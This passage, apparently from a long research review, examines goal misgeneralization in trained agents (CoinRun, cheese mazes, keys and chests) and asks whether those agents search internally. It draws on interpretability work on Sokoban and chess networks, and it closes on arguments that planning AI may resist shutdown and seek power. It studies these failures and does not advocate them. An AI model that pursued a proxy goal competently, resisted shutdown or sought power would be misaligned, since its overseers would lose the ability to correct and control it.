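| Fabre, 1879 | one wasp repeated the inspection 40 times; in another colony, wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials |
| The Peckhams, around 1900 | one wasp stopped inspecting after four to seven repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | up to 20 repeats in a related species |
| Teschner, 1959 | three or four repeats in another species |
| Brockmann, 1985 | of 31 wasps, 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 broke off and dragged the prey in, 5 gave up the search, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

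Repeating the visit may also be useful to the wasp. Jane Brockmann thought prey can get stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, and Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn round.

Keijzer's criticism undermines a bad argument that insects don't search, but it doesn't show that they do. A wasp that changes its routine after the fifth failure may have considered alternatives, or its response may weaken with repetition. Getting stuck doesn't rule out search either, since even SEARCHER gets stuck when its simulation is wrong.

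Of the four cases, the insects at lamps are the best evidence for competence without search, because three corrections are enough to reproduce the behaviour. The evidence from the other three is much weaker. Researchers know which cue matters to mayflies but not how a mayfly compares one surface with another, and *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016) says that such mechanisms are poorly understood in general. Falling into a trap does not show that an animal is unable to plan. *Evolution of the polycrisis* applies the concept to people, who eat too much sugar even though they plan a great deal.

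### A wrong goal or a plain failure?

Bruce Robertson told the journalist Cottier that a trapped animal's behaviour "is actually perfectly miscalibrated", because it prefers the worst option available. A system that stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal is more worrying than one that breaks down, a distinction the next section makes precise.

The mayflies fit that description. Over asphalt, they performed their species' complete egg-laying flight, facing into the breeze and touching down repeatedly. When females reached the edge of a smooth, dark patch, they turned back. This behaviour was skilful, but the surface was wrong. The male beetles also found the bottles and held on to them, but could not mate with them.

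Insects at lamps control the angle of their backs accurately, but many of them stall or crash. They are therefore the weakest example of competent pursuit, at least if the pursuit has to achieve something beyond the animal's own posture. Their mechanism is nevertheless the best understood of these examples.

"Lay eggs where the light is polarized" predicts the mayfly's behaviour better than "lay eggs in water", even if we suppose that the mayfly mistook the road for water. The females touched the dry asphalt several times before laying, and contact didn't stop them. An animal that wanted water and could recognize it by touch would have left, so the mayfly either can't tell wet from dry or doesn't use the information.

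### Selection compared with training

Neither selection nor training distinguishes a cue from a benefit that always accompanies it. Polarized light accompanied water for the mayfly's ancestors, just as redness accompanied the door for the maze agent in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Unlike the maze example, the tray experiment also shows that a preference can keep growing beyond the range in which selection or training tested it, so the most attractive object may be one that never occurred during either process.

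Natural selection and gradient descent correct errors differently. Selection works through animals dying or failing to breed, and it needs many generations. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter after each batch of examples, and the developers choose the examples. They can add a known trap to the training data, which is roughly like raising a million generations of mayflies beside a road. But they have to find the trap first. Kriska and colleagues had to work out that polarization was the cue, because people can hardly see it. A network may likewise rely on features that its developers never think to vary.

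Another difference is that animals keep learning throughout their lives, while a frozen network doesn't. The difference is smaller than it seems because many traps give an animal nothing to learn from. A deployed system that never gets feedback on the results of its actions would be in the frog's position, even if its weights could still change.

The animal cases also give no basis for estimating how common such failures would be in AI. Biologists look for traps and write about the ones they find, and 100 species is a tiny share of all animals. Many animals respond well to new conditions from the start, some because a new predator resembles a familiar one. The examples do show that competent misdirection is possible in simple systems.

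Selection favors animals that reproduce, and a trapped mayfly leaves no offspring, so the error tends to disappear along with the animals that make it. By contrast, a trained system's errors mostly harm other people, and the system can keep making them unless somebody notices and retrains it or switches it off.

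## Trained agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

Researchers can deliberately cause a trained agent to make the same kind of error as mayflies that lay their eggs on asphalt. They let a cue accompany the goal throughout training, then separate the two and watch which one the agent follows. In January 2020, before anyone had published such experiments on deep reinforcement learning agents, Matthew Barnett argued in a post that the error doesn't depend on internal search. The post followed up on Barnett's complaint that the term "mesa-optimizer" is too narrow.

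### The lander that seeks red ground

Barnett describes a switch-case agent, named after the programming construct that picks one of several branches based on a value. The agent loops forever, classifying the current situation and then carrying out the actions stored for it.

The example is a simulated lunar lander, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. Its programmers reward it for landing between two flags, and in training the ground between the flags is always red. The agent might learn these rules:

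| Where the agent sees red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the landing pads are later blue and a crater is red, the same rules steer the lander into the crater. Barnett points out that the agent located the red ground correctly and that nothing in its rules refers to pads. The agent therefore isn't mistaking the crater for a pad, and better perception wouldn't correct the error.

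Few people would doubt that a lander could learn three such rules. Most replies were about whether an agent built this way could become capable enough to do serious harm. Barnett had tried to show that it could by imagining an agent with a much larger library of stored actions, including subroutines that prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris, whose outer loop would still only match situations to subroutines.

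Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, objected that computing the fastest route to Paris involves search, and asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics work equally well. An agent that cries when in pain and smiles at a possible mate by reflex, but otherwise searches for the actions that yield the most grandchildren, isn't meaningfully different from one that only searches.

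Barnett answered that the route search was just a subroutine, and that the misalignment was in the structure that called it. Kokotajlo, who had read the post as a claim about agents that don't search at all, accepted this.

This answer is effective against the 2019 framework, but it makes a concession. Suppose an assistant has learned to plan a trip to Paris whenever its owner has a holiday, because in training the owner always went there. This year the owner wants to go to Rome. The route search's objective, the shortest trip to Paris, would look fine to anyone who inspected it, because the fault is in the rule that called the search. But much of the assistant's competence comes from search, so the example doesn't show what a system without any search could do.

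Hubinger thought the switch-case agent was just an optimizer whose objective depends on a switch statement, which fits the idea of a mesa-optimizer fairly well. Barnett replied with the example of a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can write an objective for this person, with one part for heads and another for tails, but Barnett thought it no more informative than writing one for a calculator. Hubinger still found such piecewise objectives natural and expected researchers to be able to interpret a fixed switch easily. Hubinger was more worried about an agent whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own search, as seems to happen in humans.

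Hubinger also granted that simple agents like the lander could go wrong in this way. He expected, though with considerable uncertainty, that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would still need optimization. Rohin Shah mostly agreed with Barnett, but noted that the post had not convinced people with other intuitions. Neither side had evidence from trained agents.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

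Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) published the first experimental demonstrations of such agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish two ways an agent can fail in an unfamiliar environment. In a failure of capability generalization, it loses its skills and, for example, gets stuck or moves at random. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The goal it then appears to pursue is its behavioural objective.

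Their formal definition uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it gets low reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-seeking models than under the device models. The same calculation shows which goals fit the paths best.

They checked this on a small grid, using four kinds of path they generated for the test. Lower numbers in the table mean better explanations.

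| Policy | Agent models (−log probability) | Device models (−log probability) | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets lost when it starts from a new square | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The policy that goes to the wrong place counts as an agent just as clearly as the one that finds the goal. The definition is hard to apply in complex environments because the calculation quickly becomes too large, so for the video games in the same paper, the classification relies on watching what the agent does. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define low reward.

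### Coins, cheese and keys

The games came from Procgen, a set of arcade-like environments with randomly generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agents were feedforward neural networks, which turn the current screen into a move and have no memory of earlier screens. Langosco and colleagues trained them with PPO, the model-free algorithm also used in the experiments on lookahead.

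In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, against a wall. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, dodging enemies as skilfully as before. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made this much less common.

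They also used two versions of a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese:

- In one, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When it was somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner. The agents still relied on location until that region was quite large.
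- In the other, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out mazes where the way to the gem led through the line).

The last game was the one with keys and chests that Barnett had proposed in 2019. Opening a chest uses up a key and is the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, at the top of the screen.

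### The actor and the critic learned different goals

PPO trains a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic). Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. An agent that acted greedily on the critic's estimates would stop at the wall, or turn back after passing it, because the estimate peaks just before the wall. The agent instead kept moving right, through the wall, in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor had learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "reach the wall", while the programmers wanted the agent to get the coin.

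The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization and describes the agent as navigating to the coin's original location. This isn't quite right, because in the wall test the agent doesn't stop there. The mistake is easy to make because the description matches the agent's behaviour in every ordinary level. The test also shows that an agent's learned value function can be misleading about what its policy pursues.

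### Examples beyond reinforcement learning

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition meant to apply to any learning system. Under this definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new setting, it has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour doesn't fit that goal and does fit another one. A system counts as having an ability if a little tuning is enough to bring it out. The definition excludes systems that can no longer do the intended task, and it doesn't require an internal representation of a goal.

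Shah and colleagues constructed most of their examples deliberately, but they came across one by accident. An agent in a 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every time. In training, a partner often visits them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its own past rewards. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure and did much less damage.

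Two other examples show how an agent's own success can change its environment. In the first, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and can pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained it in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes didn't do this. In the second example, an agent gets reward for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, and it took a long time to learn to hold back.

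They also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without any reinforcement learning. The prompt contained ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, in which the model asks for their values and then answers. When the problem was 6 + 2, with nothing unknown, Gopher often asked what 6 was before answering.

Their simplest example has no neural network. An assistant learns a user's flight preferences by weighting cost, stops and flying at night, then books the flight with the highest total. Alice's real weights are −1 per unit of cost, −5 per stop and −3 for a night flight. In both bookings the assistant learns from, she took the only non-stop flight, which was at night and wasn't the cheapest. An assistant with weights of 1, −5 and 2 would make the same choices. Given two non-stop flights, one by day costing 3 and one at night costing 9, it scores them 3 and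 11 and books the night flight. Alice would score them −3 and −12, so she would prefer the day flight.

The flight assistant scores every option and keeps the best, so it is a selector. A system can pursue the wrong goal with or without search, because the cause is training examples that fit more than one goal. Shah and colleagues make the same point, though some of their examples use the word "goal" loosely. One is an image classifier for skin cancer, which makes bad predictions but doesn't act to bring about an outcome. It had partly learned to detect rulers, because photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them.

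### Why the proxy wins

Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Almost any real task meets both conditions, so whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on what its network and algorithm learn easily. They expect agents to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that are denser, meaning that the agent encounters them more often and so has more to learn from.

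It is hard to predict what will be simple for a network. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes to learn why earlier agents had preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Part of the reason may be that the original game shrank the image before the agent saw it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. But the preference remained when they fixed this.

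Ramanauskas and Şimşek's main explanation is that the agents see yellow differently from people. The network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid will also find the yellow gem there, but a red line barely shows up. When the researchers tested agents with a green line instead of a red one, many chose the line, as if they now cared about shape. Which grid an agent relied on was arbitrary and could change if the training was repeated with a different random seed. In another batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

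Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for regularities behind such preferences. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. Then they offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. When they gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs, even though nothing in training required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

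Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the 2022 result. Agents often kept preferences from the first stage through the second, even when the second stage never rewarded those preferences. Brown and Young explain this with a small model that adds up a value for each feature of an object. Training raises the goal object's total to a fixed level, and the object's features share the increase.

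Suppose the fixed level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. (In the full model some are easier than others.) Training on a red cross gives red a value of 2 and the cross shape a value of 2. Training next on a red plus starts from a total of 2, since red already has some value, so red and plus each gain only 1:

| Feature | After the red cross | After the red plus | Training on the red plus alone |
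|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Plus | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The old value for crosses remains, and the value for red has limited the new value for pluses. In this simplified version, the agent would prefer a red cross (5) to the red plus it trained on last (4). The full model has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, and when Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages reasonably well. They used one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single run per training history, so the ranking of shape over colour probably won't carry over to other systems, though the persistence of early goals seems more likely to.

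### Situations that tell the goals apart

If the problem is that training rarely includes situations that separate the proxy from the goal, the obvious remedy is to add more of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out when ordinary training will contain enough of these situations. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls more than a given amount C short of the best possible return on the true goal.

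Ordinary training maximizes the average return over training levels, but in practice it stops a little short of the maximum. Let ε be that shortfall, α the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with returns between 0 and 1. Their first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, some policy will come within ε of the maximum training return, pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment, and lose more than βC on the true goal there. For example, if α is 1%, ignoring the cheese lowers the average training return by at most 0.01, so training that stops within 0.02 of the maximum may not rule it out. With β at 90% and C at 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to find such a policy.

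Their alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between what the agent earned in a level and what the best policy would have earned. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will choose levels where the cheese is far from the corner. The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the best possible worst case is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for any mix of levels. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so the best possible worst case is zero. A policy within ε of that has at most ε regret in any level, and therefore in any mix of levels.

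They tested this in three grid worlds: one where cheese is usually in a corner, one where cheese is usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With ordinary training, distinguishing levels had to make up about 10% of the training levels in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game, before the agents generalized as intended. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every environment.

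The adversarial methods stored high-regret levels and trained on them repeatedly. One of them also made small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner game, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When given the exact best possible return, the editing method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

In real tasks, the best possible return is rarely known exactly. When the editing method had to estimate it from the best result so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the key game, because an agent seldom reaches a high score by chance in levels where chests are scarce. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have got it wrong.

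The adversary can't help if no available level is distinguishing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge substantially in some other one, a highly capable agent that pursues the wrong goal there can still be optimal throughout training, so reward alone can't rule it out.

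### Did these agents search?

The Procgen agents had no built-in planner, but they could still have learned to compare routes internally. Langosco and colleagues state that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization, and that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization.

Some trained agents certainly don't search. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) describes a way to train decision-tree policies, which anyone can read as a list of if-then rules. One tree had to reach a goal in the top right corner of a grid while avoiding lava. It learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava, which solved that grid every time, but it got stuck when the goal and the lava moved.

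The paper presents this as goal misgeneralization, but by the 2022 definition it looks more like lost capability, since the agent doesn't reach anything. Similarly, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents playing Pong can learn to place their paddle by watching the opponent's paddle, which always follows the ball. When they hid the opponent, a deep network that had been scoring well with this wrong cue could no longer catch the ball or play competently.

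A decision tree could easily learn REACTOR's rules for red things. It would pursue the wrong goal without using search, and would do so competently on an open grid, but the first obstacle would stop it. This is roughly Hubinger's point about robust capabilities.

The maze agents are harder to classify. They reached the wrong object in mazes they had never seen, getting around walls that would have stopped REACTOR. If they did this with learned heuristics alone, that would be evidence against Hubinger's view, at least for mazes. If they had learned to compare routes, the best-known examples of goal misgeneralization could be cases of mesa-optimization.

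## Do model-free agents search internally?

The label "model-free" describes only the training algorithm, so the maze agents may still compare routes internally. If predicting the results of its actions earns a network more reward, PPO strengthens the computations that make those predictions. Finding out whether an agent searches therefore requires examining the trained network's internal computations.

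### What would count as evidence

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as just a sequence of future actions, and say a network searches only if it compares several complete or partial plans.

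Together these suggest looking for three things:

1. An observer can read the agent's future moves from its internal activity before it makes them.
2. The activity contains more than one option, and something in the network picks between them.
3. Altering the represented moves changes what the agent does.

The second is the hardest to establish and matters most. A network that behaved like REACTOR could meet the other two without comparing anything.

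### Sokoban

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on the puzzle game Sokoban. The network has three layers with a grid-shaped memory matching the board, and it runs through them three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels. Two networks with built-in planning machinery solved 84% and 56%.

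The researchers then made the trained network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, letting it compute but not move. It solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. They took this as a sign of planning, and it is a good one, but extra time helps any iterative method. The heater from the section on feedback, for example, gets closer to its target with every step without searching.

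Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on a network of this kind to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any. A probe multiplies the 32 numbers that the network stores for a square by learned weights to score each possible answer. It has only 160 parameters, so it can't compute much on its own, and it did far better than a probe that saw only the board.

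The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait five steps, the arrows matched its later moves more closely. In some levels the arrows first formed a short route that didn't work, then changed to a longer one.

To test whether the plan affects what the agent does, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's activity at squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for moving along the long route at that route's first square. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with roughly 30% when they added random directions. The same method made the agent push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels.

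Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran their experiments on standard hard levels rather than purpose-built ones. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also explained why waiting helps. The network often walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step slightly reduces its reward, and its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Making the network wait six steps removed about 75% of the early circles.

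Even so, they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They had found one plan that improves over time, but no stored value for competing plans.

### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the process through the weights and found 59 channels (grids of numbers covering the board) that store planned paths. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares and a "right" channel on the next two. Erasing these channels' memory of earlier steps cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels' memory cut it by 10.5%.

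The network builds a route like this:

1. It marks squares next to boxes and targets as possible parts of a route.
2. On each pass, its weights extend these pieces forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a path and erase its last part, which leaves room for another route.
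4. Where two directions compete for one square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared in the network's activity at first, but within a couple of steps one had suppressed the other. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

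This is much better evidence of comparison than the earlier work had. Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, as did *Pacing Outside the Box*, an earlier forum post about the replicated network. The network fits the 2019 definition only on a generous reading, because it doesn't score each route by its length. It tends to choose shorter routes because they connect to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

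But breadth-first search, which explores all squares one step away, then two, and so on, also finds the shortest path without scoring complete routes, and it would be odd to deny that it searches. The Sokoban network probably belongs near the middle of the continuum from brute force to lookup table, with methods that exploit a problem's structure but still work in rounds. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained.

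### Chess

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, discussed earlier for its strength without explicit search, learned to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it isn't model-free. But it chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers, so any look-ahead has to happen inside that pass.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a copy of the board with a small change, such as one piece added or removed, chosen to alter the best move. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activity for a single square from the run on the changed board into the run on the original.

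The network's choice of move depended unusually heavily on the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in a late-middle layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any ordinary square averaged 0.55. A probe also predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

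They found that a single attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, often carries the information back from the later move to the current one. Setting it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks (2025)* studies the same network further.

These results meet the first and third conditions. Jenner and colleagues didn't test the second, and they reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines of play. Each of their puzzles also has one winning line, which suits look-ahead along a single path.

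In a later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the last layers replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a quieter move.

When the researchers steered the network's activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training target did not favour the quiet moves either, since the search that produces Leela's training data put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move on average. So a network can look ahead and find the correct move but play a different one, in which case someone who predicted its move from the look-ahead would be wrong.

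### What a network without memory can do

The Sokoban network can start working out a route on one step and continue on the next, unlike the feedforward agents that misgeneralized in the Procgen games, which have only as many rounds of computation per step as they have layers.

That limits how far it can plan but doesn't rule planning out, as Leela shows. Both Sokoban teams also found signs of planning in a feedforward network trained on the game. In Guez and colleagues' comparison, a large feedforward network solved 96% of levels and the recurrent network solved 99%, so the feedforward network failed several times as often. Memory alone wasn't enough for strong performance, since a recurrent network whose memory wasn't arranged as a grid solved only 74%. A small network of that type also didn't benefit from waiting.

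Language models also produce each word in a fixed number of layers, though they can reread what they have already written. Jenner and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Koyena Pal and others that partly decoded later words from a model's activity at earlier ones. That study didn't focus on whether the represented words affect the current choice, and decoding them doesn't show that the model compares continuations. Models that reason in text can also try out alternatives in writing, so the whole system could still search even if no single pass through the layers does.

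### The maze and CoinRun networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the mouse agents from the experiments on goal misgeneralization. In training, the cheese had always been in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. They ran the agent in thousands of mazes with the cheese elsewhere and looked at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge.

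The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A simple formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would. One of them, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after controlling for the number of steps along the path. An agent that compared routes by length would not need this distance. This suggests that the sight of nearby cheese attracts the mouse, although a planner whose goal depended on what was close by could behave the same way.

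About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This didn't work for every location, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

A single number seems to steer the agent directly, but this isn't evidence against search, because overwriting the lamp's position would redirect both SEARCHER and REACTOR. The experiment shows that the network represents a place to go, but not how it finds the way. Success in unfamiliar mazes doesn't settle this either. These mazes have no loops, so one can solve them without comparing routes, by repeatedly blocking off dead ends until a single path remains.

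*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) applies a similar approach to an agent that plays CoinRun. The agent has no memory and sees one small image at a time. The researchers found features that detect coins, enemies and buzzsaws and feed into the agent's estimate of success. When they edited the weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws, the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed.

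Some of the agent's rare mistakes look reactive. In one, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view, and the agent jumped too far and hit it. But a planner without memory would make the same mistake. The researchers weren't looking for planning, and they trained the agent on a slightly different version of the game from the one in which agents later ran past the coin.

### Which misgeneralizing agents lack search?

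| Agent that went wrong | What is known about search inside it |
|---|---|
| Decision tree on the lava grid | none, since anyone can read its rules |
| Flight-booking assistant | it scores every flight and takes the best |
| Mouse in the maze | it represents the cheese's position; comparison of routes untested |
| CoinRun agent | a similar agent has object detectors; planning untested |
| Keys-and-chests agent | untested |
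| Agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres | untested |

The decision tree is the only agent in the table that clearly lacks search, and it got stuck when the goal moved, so it is a poor example of competence. None of these studies shows a neural network skilfully pursuing the wrong goal without search. The evidence of planning is strongest for the Sokoban networks, but they have no comparable record of pursuing a wrong goal.

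More behavioural tests won't fill this gap, because behaviour can mislead in both directions. A system that benefits from extra time may only be refining a single answer. About a fifth of the puzzles that Leela "forgot" were checkmates in two moves, and someone who saw it miss these would reasonably conclude that it doesn't look ahead, although its look-ahead was working.

Bush and colleagues' method would be worth applying to the maze network. Researchers could probe the network's activity for routes to the cheese and to the corner before the mouse reaches the fork. If both were there, and suppressing one made the mouse take the other, the best-known misgeneralizing agent would be comparing routes. Finding neither would be weaker evidence for a mesa-controller, because the network might store its routes in a form that the probe can't detect.

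## Do arguments for power-seeking require a planner?

Whether the maze agents compare routes matters outside mazes because the best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe concerns systems that work out what would help them reach their goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on, holds resources and keeps its options open, so even an agent with a harmless goal might resist shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A robot that runs REACTOR can't fetch the coffee after being switched off either, but it does nothing to prevent the shutdown.

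### From useful to pursued

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the classic version of the argument, now called instrumental convergence. Their lists of intermediate goals include survival, resources, information and keeping one's final goal unchanged. Bostrom argued that reaching such goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim about what would be useful to an agent from the claim about what agents will do.

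Keeping the heater plugged in is useful for a thermostat's target, because the room is then more likely to stay at 20 degrees. But if someone reaches for the plug, the thermostat doesn't respond. The usefulness of an action doesn't by itself cause a system to take it. A planner chooses useful actions by predicting the results of each option. Without a planner, an engineer has to add a protection such as a backup battery, or training has to reward whatever kept the system running.

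The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith puts planning into the argument explicitly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and whose model shows what they could achieve by gaining power over people.
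2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy these systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

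Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk has six premises. He put the overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The first premise describes systems that plan, and the other five are about those systems. Carlsmith wanted to avoid relying on utility maximization, but he still ties the incentive to seek power to "suitable types of planning". The argument doesn't cover systems that don't plan, so it leaves open whether they are safe.

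Planning alone isn't enough either. SEARCHER plans, but its simulation contains only a grid, a robot and a lamp. It can't represent an off switch, so it would be as easy to unplug as REACTOR.

*Two senses of "optimizer"*, a 2019 post by a co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, finds a gap of this kind in Bostrom's own writing. Bostrom suggested that software with a sophisticated enough internal search might find a plan to acquire more computers and eliminate anyone who could interrupt it. But solving equations by search doesn't make a program choose its outputs for their effects on the world. A commenter answered that a program searching for the fastest way to compute something might select a program that takes over other machines. That could happen if the search covers programs with outside effects and can predict those effects, which again requires a model of the world.

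### Three chances in four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) began to formalize instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They ask what the best policy looks like for most reward functions, when nobody knows which one the agent has.

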